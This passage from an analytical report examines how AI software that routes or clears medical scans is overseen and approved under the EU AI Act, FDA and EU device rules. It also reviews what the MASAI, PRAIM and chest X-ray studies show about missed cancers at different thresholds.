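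Deferral changes where automation bias can arise. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists learning to defer among the design choices that might reduce it. A radiologist who receives a scan without the AI's answer has less to rely on, but the deferral itself may influence her, as the survey experiment with clinicians suggested. For the scans the AI keeps, the person most likely to rely on it too much is the manager who approves a threshold because a false omission rate of 0.15% looks tiny, and training radiologists wouldn't help that manager.

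Overseers may also overrule the AI too often. Laux and Ruschemeier note that providers have a reason to design systems that encourage this, because the Act names only over-reliance. In the running example, an overseer who sent doctors hundreds of healthy scans that the AI had kept would take up time the doctors need for the deferred ones.

### Why compliance is hard to test

A single decision rarely proves automation bias. If an overseer does not override the AI on a scan it kept, and the scan turns out to show a cancer, she may have trusted the AI too much or looked carefully and missed it. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts would have to rely on experts, who could examine her working conditions and use time stamps to check how long she spent on each decision.

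To show that a bias led to a wrong decision, one also has to know the right decision. In screening, a later diagnosis may reveal it, but fairness can be harder to judge. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. This fails the provider's own measure of fairness, but an overseer might still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't depend on that ratio alone.

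*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking compliance. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether the overseer knows about automation bias, has had suitable training and has a stop button. The hospital could tick all three boxes even if nobody ever looked at a kept scan.

The alternative is an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set period and researchers count how many bad outputs the overseers catch. This gives better evidence, but it is expensive and requires expertise that many hospitals lack. The result may not hold at another hospital or after a software update. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist leaves doubt. They warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could pass as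 compliant, since an organisation can always argue afterwards that it chose the best one possible.

Routing makes such an experiment harder because the errors are so rare. An overseer who read 1,000 kept scans would see fewer than one cancer on average, so researchers would have to add scans with known cancers. The galaxy experiment suggests that her score on this unrealistic mix might not predict her performance on an ordinary day.

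### What the provider would have to show

A European standard on human oversight may eventually give providers more definite guidance. The draft, published in Germany as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for comment until 7 October 2026. Its categories of oversight measures include retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring, and one section covers cases where people can't intervene in real time. This suggests that later review can count as oversight, though probably not that it is enough for every system.

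Until there is a final standard, the provider of a routing system would have to argue from Article 14 itself that its system complies. It should begin with the scans the system keeps, because the doctors who read the deferred scans don't oversee those scans. The provider would have to specify who does, what that person can see, and how she can send a kept scan to a doctor before the result goes out.

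The provider would also have to explain what happens when someone stops the system. If the hospital switches off the routing, 10,000 scans go to doctors whose schedules allow for 3,000, and the delay could harm patients. Stopping is safe only if the hospital can find more readers or has decided which scans can wait. A queue-dependent policy leaves every new case to the AI when the doctors' queue is full, so an overseer would have the most reason to stop the system when the doctors had no room for the extra cases.

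Article 13 requires the instructions to state the system's expected accuracy. For routing, that should mean a figure for each threshold the hospital may choose, in terms a manager can understand. "Five unseen cancers among 7,000 kept scans, twelve among 8,000" is more useful than "0.07% and 0.15%". The provider should also set limits on how far the hospital may move the threshold. If the hospital makes a change that the provider did not plan for and that affects the system's compliance, the Act may treat the change as a substantial modification, which would give the hospital the provider's duties.

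The most convincing evidence would be a test in which overseers with a realistic workload had to notice that the AI was missing too many cancers and respond in time. The provider could run this test and recommend how many kept scans someone should review each month. But only the hospital can give that person time for the reviews and the authority to lower the threshold if the results are bad, even if doing so lengthens the waiting list.

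## What do medical device regulators approve when software routes patients?

Hospitals can usually buy software that routes patients only after a regulator, or an organisation acting for one, has approved it as a medical device. The approval is for a stated purpose, and normally specifies what the software may do with a scan, which patients and equipment it suits, and what kind of professional should act on the result. Sometimes it also specifies the threshold. It doesn't specify how many doctors will read the deferred scans or how many scans each will read in a day, although both affect how many cancers a service misses.

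A maker may need a second approval to sell similar software for a different job. In October 2025, the Berlin company Vara received a European certificate for AI that reads mammograms as an independent second reader. In September 2026 it received another, for AI that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. The first certificate covers both screening and diagnostic use, but the second covers only organised screening, so it doesn't allow the software to clear the mammogram of a woman who came in with a lump.

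### Software that only changes the order

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts devices in class I, II or III, with the strictest review for class III. A new kind of device starts in class III by default, but its maker can ask for a lower class through the De Novo procedure. If the FDA agrees, later makers can use the shorter 510(k) procedure, in which they show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

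The FDA created a device type for triage software in February 2018, when it authorised Viz.ai's ContaCT, which looks for stroke-causing blockages in the brain's large blood vessels. According to a copy of the FDA's decision summary in Innolitics' *DEN170073 · Viz.Al, Inc. · QAS · Feb 13, 2018 · Radiology*, the software measures how far contrast dye has filled the vessels on a CT scan. If the filled stretch is shorter than a fixed threshold of 60 mm, the software alerts a specialist by phone. A radiologist reads the scan as usual, with or without an alert.

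FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) wrote this arrangement into the definition of the device type, in section 892.2080 of the federal device rules. Such software "does not remove cases from a reading queue", and every case still gets the usual reading by default, so the software decides no cases on its own.

In a test on 300 scans, half of them with a blockage, ContaCT caught 87.8% of the blockages and correctly sent no alert for 89.6% of the other scans. Missing about one blockage in eight is tolerable only because a radiologist reads every scan. In 44 cases where the software found a real blockage, it alerted the specialist about seven minutes after the scan on average, compared with 59 minutes under usual care.

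In its summary, the FDA treats a false alert as a small disruption for the specialist that doesn't affect the patient. That is reasonable for a single alert. But about 89% of the alerts in the test were right because half the scans showed a blockage. If only one scan in ten did, the same accuracy would produce 88 correct and 94 false alerts per 1,000 scans. The specialist would then dismiss more alerts than she acted on, and the FDA's conditions for this type of software don't limit how many she may receive.

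Reordering a queue can also harm the patients who move back. Suppose a radiologist takes ten minutes per scan and the software moves six scans to the front. A patient whose stroke the software missed then waits an extra hour and is worse off than if the hospital had never installed it. The FDA lists this risk in its order, but the remedies it requires, testing and labelling by the maker, would not give the hospital another radiologist.

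The approval covers who receives the alert. Makers of triage software must describe the intended user and the training that user needs, and they must show that triage works, for example by measuring how much sooner specified clinicians review urgent images. When it announced the ContaCT decision, the FDA named vascular neurologists and others with similar training as the intended users, and said that they must still review the images on a clinical workstation. The hospital determines whether such a person is available when an alert arrives at night.

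### Software that gives a result without a specialist

Two months after ContaCT, the FDA authorised software that settles some cases by itself. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, in primary care clinics where no eye specialist is present. If it finds more than mild disease, the clinic should refer the patient to an eye-care provider immediately. If it can't produce a result, the clinic should retest or refer the patient at once. Everyone else should return later for another test. The patients it doesn't refer are kept cases, since no specialist looks at their photographs.

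According to the FDA summary that Innolitics reproduces, the software is intended only for adults with diabetes who have never been diagnosed with this eye disease, photographed with one model of camera. The FDA reviewed a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, where the camera operators had no experience of eye imaging and received four hours of training. The software had to detect at least 85% of patients with the disease and clear at least 82.5% of those without it. It achieved 87.4% and 89.5% among the 819 patients with usable results.

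Of the 581 patients whom IDx-DR cleared, 25 had the disease, a false omission rate of 4.3%. The study deliberately recruited some patients with high blood sugar, so the rate in an ordinary clinic would probably be lower. A regulator may accept even the study's error rate when many patients would otherwise get no eye examination. Breast-screening software faces a harder comparison because doctors already read every scan.

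The requirements for this device type, section 886.1100, cover more of what happens in the clinic than those for triage software. According to the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, the maker must provide a training programme, test its effect on the people who take the photographs, and test the software under the conditions in which clinics will use it. The requirements contain much less about the specialist who receives the referrals, and an eye clinic with a six-month waiting list would get the same referrals as one with free appointments the next day.

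Minimum accuracy requirements don't determine the best threshold either. In the running example, the routing policy passes 95% of cancers to doctors when the AI keeps 7,000 scans and 88% when it keeps 8,000. Both settings would meet an 85% minimum for detecting disease, though the second misses more cancers than doctors would without the AI. Neither would meet an 82.5% minimum for clearing healthy people, because the AI clears only about 71% of healthy women at the first setting and 81% at the second. To meet that minimum, the service would have to let the AI keep more scans. A regulator would presumably choose other minimums for breast screening, but it would face the same problem if it set them without considering how well doctors do alone.

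### Removing normal scans from the queue

The software in the running example fits neither of these US device types. Triage software may not remove scans from the queue, and the other type covers only images of the eye. Researchers call software that takes normal-looking scans out of the queue a rule-out device. Doctors still read the suspicious scans, as with ContaCT, but no specialist reads the rest, as with IDx-DR. As a new kind of device, it would be in class III unless the FDA granted a De Novo request.

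*Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (2023) describes how researchers can simulate a rule-out device by running the algorithm on past scans, removing those it labels negative, and counting what doctors had found in the rest. The method assumes that doctors would read the remaining scans exactly as they did before. The simulated device can therefore never find an extra cancer and can only cancel recalls for further tests, some needless and some correct.

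A regulator therefore has to decide how many needless recalls are worth one missed cancer. Suppose, in the running example, that doctors find 82% of cancers wherever they look and wrongly recall 5% of healthy women. If the software kept 7,000 scans from doctors, about 350 women would avoid a needless recall, but the service would miss about four cancers that doctors would have found, or one for roughly every 85 recalls avoided. The higher threshold would keep back another 1,000 scans, sparing 50 more women a recall but missing nearly six more cancers, or one for about every nine recalls avoided. Approving "the device" without a threshold would leave the choice between these trade-offs open.

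The assumption that doctors behave consistently is also doubtful, as the galaxy experiment suggested. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* models the removal of 10% to 70% of mammograms and calls for studies in which radiologists read first without AI, then with it at several thresholds. If their accuracy changes with the threshold, evidence gathered at one threshold is weak support for using another.

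In August 2026, the FDA (2026) opened a consultation on medical devices that use generative AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the FDA's proposal to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be. Software that scores mammograms usually isn't generative, but the same two measures would separate it from ContaCT, which never acts alone, even though a missed stroke may be as serious as a missed cancer.

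### Moving the threshold after approval

Makers often want to improve software after they have sold it. When a maker first applies for approval, it can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the maker will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without another 510(k). Few makers have used the option. *April 2026* (2026), a review of that month's decisions by the consultancy Innolitics, counted plans for three of 27 AI devices. But the eCFR now lists a type of radiology software, for taking measurements from images, with such a plan in its name.

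IDx-DR had a precursor to these plans, a protocol for deciding when a change to the algorithm needed a new 510(k). The concern was that a change might alter how often the software wrongly cleared or wrongly referred patients. Moving a threshold always carries this risk, even if the model stays the same.

A plan could still cover such a move if it set suitable limits. For example, the maker might promise to use only thresholds that keep the false omission rate below 0.1%. That would allow the setting at 7,000, where the rate is 0.07%, but not the one at 8,000, where it is 0.15%. A limit of 0.2% would allow both, although seven of the extra 1,000 scans show cancer. That is a rate of 0.7%, close to the 1% rate across the whole service. It would be safer to limit the rate among the newly kept scans as well as the average.

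A plan has to stay within the product's existing purpose. The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts agreed on this in joint principles published in 2023. A plan could therefore let a maker adjust when triage software sends an alert, but not turn it into software that removes scans from the queue. The EU AI Act's rule on substantial modifications similarly allows for changes that the provider planned in advance.

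These plans bind the maker. If the approved software has a setting that ranges from 7,000 to 8,000 kept scans, a manager who adjusts it is using the device rather than changing it. The regulator has in effect approved both ends of the range, and the hospital chooses between them.

### Attempts to exempt triage software from review

Some makers and officials prefer less review before sale. In January 2021, the outgoing Trump administration proposed to exempt a range of devices, including AI software, from 510(k) review. AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software* reported that the Biden administration dropped the plan that April, saying it lacked adequate scientific support.

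In October 2025, a consultancy acting for the radiology AI company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software, including triage software. According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, makers that already had a clearance could have carried out studies after sale instead of submitting a new 510(k) for each new capability. The Radiological Society of North America objected that this would let entirely new products into clinical use without review. The American College of Radiology instead listed conditions for any exemption. According to AuntMinnie's *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition*, one condition was that users have suitable clinical qualifications.

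The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026, for reasons Carey summarises in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The FDA saw no evidence that a maker with one clearance would be competent to develop the next product. Over several years, it had put every application for one category of detection or diagnosis software on hold, each time partly because of weak test methods or results. Many of those applications came from makers with an earlier authorisation. This record is good evidence against the argument that experienced makers need less checking.

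The petition had also argued that radiologists would readily notice if a product became less safe or effective, because they see the images. The FDA replied that the correct answer is often unknown when the software misleads a doctor. With a screening mammogram, it may take a biopsy to find out. The petition's argument would be weaker still for software that handles some cases on its own, because no radiologist sees those images.

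The FDA suggested that makers use change control plans instead, and it kept the 510(k) requirement. *FDA Clears AI-Powered Triage Software for 10 Findings on Abdominopelvic CT* (Hall, 2026) reports that the FDA cleared another triage product through a 510(k) in September 2026, for conditions such as appendicitis and kidney injury.

### How the EU classifies software

Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation determines the class of most diagnostic software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It rises to class IIb if those decisions could seriously harm someone's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

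A product above class I needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated. The notified body examines the maker's technical documents and quality system before issuing the certificate. The maker can then put the CE mark on the product and sell it across the EU. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that most AI devices need a notified body, which also makes them high-risk under the AI Act.

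Vara's certificate is for class IIb, although Rule 11 might seem to put software that clears mammograms in class III, since a missed breast cancer can be fatal. This may be because, under EU guidance on Rule 11, the class depends on both how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software contributes to the decision. Software that diagnoses a critical condition belongs in class III, while software that only guides the next step for the same condition can be in class IIb. Software may therefore be placed a class lower if its maker describes its purpose as triage rather than diagnosis. When the software keeps a case instead of passing it to a person, there is little difference between the two, since nobody makes a diagnosis afterwards.

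### Products that clear cases alone

Other companies sold such software in Europe before Vara. In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit won certification for ChestLink, which reads chest X-rays without a radiologist (The Verge Today, *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*). DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, checks magnified photographs of skin lesions for signs of cancer.

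| | ChestLink | DERM | Vara's autonomous triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class under EU rules | IIb | III | IIb |
| Cases it can clear | Chest X-rays without abnormalities | Skin lesions that it judges benign | Clearly normal screening mammograms |
| Who gets the other cases | A radiologist | A dermatologist or other clinician | At least one radiologist |
| Doctor's reading of a cleared case | None | None when used autonomously | None |

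With all of these products, no specialist reads the cleared image, so none signs a reading. The hospital or screening service still sends the result to the patient, who may well see the hospital's name on the letter and assume that a doctor looked at the image.

The conditions of use differ. Oxipit first compares ChestLink with a hospital's past reports, then runs it under supervision before letting it report alone. In England, NICE, which advises the health service on new treatments, recommended in 2025 that hospitals could use DERM for three years while they collected more evidence. That decision was separate from DERM's device certificate, and a health service can set stricter conditions than the certificate does.

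Vara's arrangement is the most directly relevant to the threshold, because a monitoring system the company supplies sets it at each site. The system also returns a site to full reading by radiologists if certain figures move outside defined limits. In the running example, a manager trying to shorten a waiting list chose the threshold. If the maker's system chooses it instead, the maker is much better placed to know how many cancers each setting will miss, and has much less excuse if the setting is wrong. The hospital still needs enough radiologists to resume full reading when the system stops.

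The Next Web also points out that the largest study behind Vara's certificate tested radiologists who used the AI as support, not AI that cleared mammograms by itself. Vara hasn't said which notified body accepted this evidence. A hospital can't learn from that study how the software performs when nobody reads the mammograms it clears.

The UK's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), lets makers sell many devices in Great Britain based on a CE mark. Britain's device law comes from an older EU directive that had no equivalent of Rule 11, and the MHRA has long planned to put more AI software into higher classes. In September 2025, it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. For X-rays, a device certificate may not be enough, because separate British radiation rules require employers to make sure someone records a clinical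 evaluation of each exposure.

### Should devices have to follow two laws?

European device law mainly regulates the maker. The AI Act also gives duties to the deployer, such as appointing competent overseers. In 2026, EU legislators argued over whether medical devices should have to comply with both laws.

MedTech Europe, which represents device makers, wanted AI requirements to apply only through device law. Its *AI Act deal lands* (2026) argues that the device rules are already rigorous, so a second set adds paperwork and could delay patients' access to new technology without making anyone safer. The European Parliament supported a single path for devices. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted both device law and the AI Act to apply, and it prevailed in the agreement of 7 May 2026. Machinery got an exemption after pressure from Germany, but medical devices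 did not.

Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk*, by three academics who study health and technology law, argues against an exemption, saying that many risks arise when clinicians use a device rather than when a company puts it on the market. Device law has no duties comparable to the AI Act's for hospitals to monitor the software and train their staff. The paper also warns that copying the Act's safeguards into device law would make them depend on later rules whose timing and content are not guaranteed. It adds that device law does too little to address biased training data and unequal results between groups of patients.

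Both sides have a point, one about software makers and the other about hospitals. A maker that already documents its software's accuracy for a notified body gains little from doing so again in another format. The legislators partly accepted this by letting the European Commission limit AI Act requirements that duplicate device law. But device law asks little of hospitals, so there is little for the AI Act to duplicate. In the running example, the hospital decides how many radiologists to employ and possibly sets the threshold. Without the AI Act's duties on deployers, EU product law would leave those decisions largely unregulated.

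The May agreement didn't settle a separate Commission proposal from 16 December 2025 to revise device law. The revision would make device law the main framework for AI in medical devices and apply the AI Act only to a limited extent. Parliament and the Council must still approve it, and MedTech Europe is now pressing its case there. Unless legislators adopt the revision in time, the AI Act's duties will apply to devices from August 2028. If they do adopt it, the revised law would need its own duties for hospitals to meet the academics' objection.

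### What approval leaves to the hospital

A certificate allows a maker to sell routing software, but no hospital has to buy it. In Vara's case, national screening guidelines may also forbid the use that the certificate covers. A hospital that adopts the software has to check that its patients and scanners match the stated purpose. It also has to decide which doctors will read the deferred scans, what they will see on their screens and how many scans they will read in a day.

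A hospital's decisions about how to use the software can outweigh the regulator's. Two hospitals could buy the same certified software and let it read the same 7,000 scans without a radiologist, yet only the one that had its radiologists spend the time saved on the deferred scans would miss fewer cancers than before. A patient could not tell from the certificate which hospital had done this.

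## What have trials of AI routing in screening shown?

To learn whether routing software helps hospitals miss fewer cancers, researchers have to compare screening with and without it. They have done this most thoroughly for breast cancer. The two main studies, one Swedish and one German, had good results, but at least one radiologist read every scan in both. Coverage was therefore zero, and neither study tested what happens when software clears scans by itself, as it does in the running example.

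### One reader or two: the Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) ran at four screening sites in south-west Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a random number generator assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. The women didn't know which group they were in, but the radiologists did. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read.

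In the trial that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scans that scored 8 or more, they looked at the images unaided and then again with the software's marks on suspicious areas. The software also flagged the riskiest 1% of scans, and radiologists were told to recall the women scanned unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

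*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the results of two years' follow-up.

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
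|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening needed 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman, and false alarms did not rise significantly. Finding more cancers helps women only if the extra ones would have harmed them, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening.

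The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the plausible range runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in return for the saved work, and AI-supported screening stayed within that limit. The result doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, so the phrase "fewer missed cancer cases" in the headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is an overstatement. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

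Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared between rounds. Chance may explain part of the gap. Ordinary screening would presumably have found some of the extra cancers a round later, and some may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused trouble. Cancers still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, where overdiagnosis is the main worry, rose from 45 to 68. About half of that increase was in high-grade cancers and none was in the lowest grade, which reduces the worry but doesn't remove it.

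All the reading took place at one centre, with one make of mammography machine and one AI product. Fifteen of the 16 radiologists had more than two years' experience, and only those 15 could read a scan alone. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method. A region with less experienced readers may not get the same results.

The saved readings are also unlikely to free much of a hospital's doctors' time. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) calculated that reading screening mammograms takes only about 9% of radiologists' working time at Norway's breast centres. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save half of that. If the change also raised the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra appointments would take more time than the AI saved. The recall rate in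 MASAI rose much less, from 1.9% to 2.1%.

### Normal tags and second looks: the German study

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Their study, PRAIM, ran from July 2021 to February 2023 and used software from Vara, which employs some of the authors.

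The software tagged 57% of scans "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. It also had a safety net for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first read such a scan without help. If she judged it unsuspicious, the software displayed a warning, marked the suspicious area and prompted her to accept or reject the suggestion. Two radiologists still read every scan independently, and a scan counted as AI-supported if at least one of them used Vara's viewer.

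After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the comparison group, an increase of 17.6% with an uncertainty range of 5.7% to 30.8%. The recall rate was slightly lower in the AI group. Safety-net warnings appeared on 2,233 scans, and radiologists changed their minds on 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

PRAIM was not randomised. The radiologists chose which viewer to use for each scan and could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read all the scans with that tag in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly for its better zoom tools. The comparison group therefore had a higher proportion of suspicious scans. Before any adjustment, the AI group's detection rate was about 8% higher, so more than half of the reported benefit depends on the adjustment.

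Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan to make this correction. They gave the most weight to scans that could plausibly have ended up in either group, judging by the AI's prediction and by which radiologists read the scan. As a check, they ran the same analysis on a dummy intervention that should have had no effect, and found almost none. That is reassuring, but weighting can correct only for differences that the researchers recorded. If a radiologist opened a scan in her usual viewer because something unrecorded about it worried her, the weighting would not correct for that. Random assignment protected MASAI from this problem.

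The study's counts may also reflect automation bias. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans tagged "normal", or 1.3 per 10,000. In the comparison group, they found 25 among 107,164 scans that the software rated the same way, or 2.3 per 10,000. The tag may have made radiologists less careful, since they spent a median of 16 seconds on scans with the tag and 30 seconds on scans with no AI verdict. They may instead have moved odd-looking scans to the other viewer. There were too few cancers, and the groups differed too much, to determine whether automation bias occurred.

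### What if nobody reads the low-scoring scans?

The MASAI results make it tempting to let AI clear low-risk scans without a radiologist. In the trial's early analysis of about 40,000 women with AI support, scans that the AI scored 1 to 7 made up 76% of the total but contained only six of the 244 cancers found. Radiologists read about 5,000 of these scans for each cancer, which takes 100 hours if they read 50 an hour, as Lång and colleagues assume. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read the scans tagged "normal" in PRAIM, the adjusted detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, with 15% fewer recalls.

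Both calculations are simulations, even though the data come from prospective studies, because radiologists did read those scans. They also leave out cancers that nobody found at screening. In earlier retrospective studies with the version of Transpara used in MASAI, only 45% of interval cancers had scored 10, and the rest had scored lower. Readers had missed those lower-scoring cancers, so leaving the scans unread would not increase the number of missed cancers, but they still count in the false omission rate.

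Radiologists also recalled some women because of symptoms they had reported, such as a lump. These accounted for 114 of the 440 recalls among scans that scored 1 to 9. Software that analyzes only the mammogram would clear these women unless the routing policy sent women with reported symptoms to a doctor.

*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* offers a more careful way to estimate the harm. It starts from past scans that doctors have already read. Let $E$ be the number of cancers that doctors found on scans the AI would clear. Let $H$ be the number they missed on the scans they would still read, and $r$ the share of those they would now catch because they have fewer scans to read. Then

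$$\text{extra missed cancers} = E - rH.$$

The researchers applied this to 114,229 mammograms from one institution, including 864 from women diagnosed with cancer within a year. They scored the scans with Mirai, an open-source model, and compared two thresholds.

| | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Scans cleared | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers on cleared scans | 49 | 223 |
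| Of these, cancers that doctors had found ($E$) | 30 | 141 |
| Cancers that doctors had missed on the other scans ($H$) | 129 | 66 |
| Extra missed cancers if $r$ is 30% | about 9 fewer | 121 more |

At the higher threshold, the service would miss 75 more cancers than before, even if doctors caught every cancer they had previously missed on the remaining scans. At the lower threshold, it would miss the same number as before if doctors caught about 23% of those previously missed cancers. A conventional statistical rule, which maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity, would have selected the higher threshold.

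The weak point is $r$, because its true value is unknown and the 30% is only an illustration. The galaxy experiment suggests that a changed mix of cases could even make people perform worse. In the running example, if doctors miss 18% of cancers wherever they occur, the fall from 18 missed cancers to 15 assumes that $r$ is just over 40%. To break even, the service needs an $r$ of 24% when the AI keeps 7,000 scans and 62% when it keeps 8,000.

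### Chest X-rays and a misleading error rate

Software that clears chest X-rays without a radiologist has a larger but less consistent record. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* covers 11 studies, in which the software cleared from 15% to 99.8% of X-rays. The pooled sensitivity, the share of abnormal X-rays the software caught, was 97.8%, but results from single studies ranged from 66.7% to 99.9%. Only two studies were prospective. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low but still concluded that the software was ready for clinical practice.

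The false omission rates calculated from the review's counts range from 0.08% to 27%. Three of the studies show that such a rate means little by itself.

| Source of the X-rays | Abnormal X-rays in the sample | Abnormal X-rays caught | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian healthcare system | 0.3% | 66.7% | 0.10% |
| Preventive examinations in Moscow | 45% | 99.9% | 0.09% |
| UK hospitals | 83% | 94.5% | 27% |

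In the Indian study, the software missed one abnormal X-ray in three, but abnormal X-rays were so rare that its false omission rate was still very low. The British software caught far more, yet its false omission rate was 270 times as high. A regulator who set only a maximum false omission rate would approve the Indian product and reject the British one. "Abnormal" also covers up to 75 kinds of finding, so missing one is not always as serious as missing a breast cancer.

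The Moscow study, with 575,549 X-rays, is the only large one from real working conditions. It reports no false alarms among 315,201 normal X-rays, so it matters a great deal how the researchers decided which were normal. The study has the same first author as the review that rated its risk of bias as low.

One argument for letting AI clear X-rays despite these doubts is that radiologists miss abnormalities too. In a Danish study in the review, AI caught 99.1% of abnormal X-rays, compared with 72.3% for the radiologists' original reports. But it did so by calling 72% of normal X-rays abnormal, so it would have saved the radiologists relatively little work.

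### What a regulator can learn from each design

Simulation is most useful for rejecting thresholds. It takes few resources and can test every threshold on the same scans. If a threshold fails even when doctors are assumed to read the remaining scans perfectly, it can be rejected without a trial. Simulation can't show that a threshold is safe, because the doctors in the data were reading under the old arrangement. Under the mammography framework, regulators could require a threshold with no net increase in missed cancers, once $r$ has been estimated in a reading test. This seems a sensible minimum, though the women whose cancers the AI misses would not be the ones who benefit from doctors reading the remaining scans better.

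*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* (2026) was a prospective study, but its routing results came from simulation. The workflow that ran live used AI as an additional reader. It found more cancers but raised the workload by 6% and recalls by 11.3%. The simulated workflows cut the workload by up to 44%.

An observational study such as PRAIM can show a regulator how people use a product. Radiologists in PRAIM switched viewers halfway through their lists, which nobody had planned and a laboratory test would not have revealed. The study covered 119 radiologists and five makes of mammography machine, so its results probably apply more widely than MASAI's, even if they are less certain. Vara updated the software ten times during the study, which is one reason to keep checking it after adoption.

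MASAI gives the strongest evidence of cause and effect, but only for the arrangement it tested. It supports approving software that sends low-scoring scans to one experienced reader, but that approval would not cover clearing scans that no doctor has read. The trial in Córdoba came closer to testing whether scans could be cleared unread, because its double reading showed what doctors found on scans that the software labelled normal.

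*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) shows why regulators shouldn't average such trials. It compares MASAI with a trial that replaced one of two radiologists with AI and a Korean study that gave AI support to single readers. Pooling the three gives a 13% rise in detection, with a range from 17% lower to 55% higher. The review advises against using that figure because the trials tested different uses of AI.

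### A result for the whole team

In both main studies, radiologists remained responsible for the reading. In MASAI, they made the final decision on whether to recall a woman, and two of them decided difficult cases together. Lång and colleagues call this a practical way to meet medicolegal requirements and contrast it with the legal uncertainty around AI that reads alone. PRAIM also left the decision to radiologists, and a head radiologist joined the two readers whenever either found a scan suspicious.

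In the MASAI trial's early analysis, 92% of scans in the AI group went to a single radiologist, so only one radiologist, instead of two, could be blamed for missing a cancer on one of those scans. The researchers had worried that radiologists reading alone would be anxious and refer more cases for joint discussion, but referrals did not increase.

The MASAI trial can't show whether a second reader would have found a particular woman's cancer. An earlier meta-analysis, which Lång and colleagues cite, found that double reading detects 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. MASAI removed most of the second readings and added risk scores, marks on the images and an instruction to recall the riskiest 1%. Together, these changes raised detection by 1.4 per 1,000. Some cancers may have been missed for lack of a second reader while more were found because of the marks, and the total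 would look the same. A hospital can therefore cite MASAI to defend adopting the arrangement, but not as evidence that a particular missed cancer was the radiologist's fault rather than the routing policy's.

PRAIM gives a closer view of individual decisions. On 1,156 scans, a radiologist saw a safety-net warning and rejected it. Eisemann and colleagues will need two to three years of follow-up to learn how many of those rejections were mistakes. Even if one of the women turns out to have had cancer, a fair reviewer would have to ask whether a competent colleague would also have rejected the warning, because fewer than one warning in ten led to a cancer diagnosis.

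## Who is liable when a routed case ends in harm?

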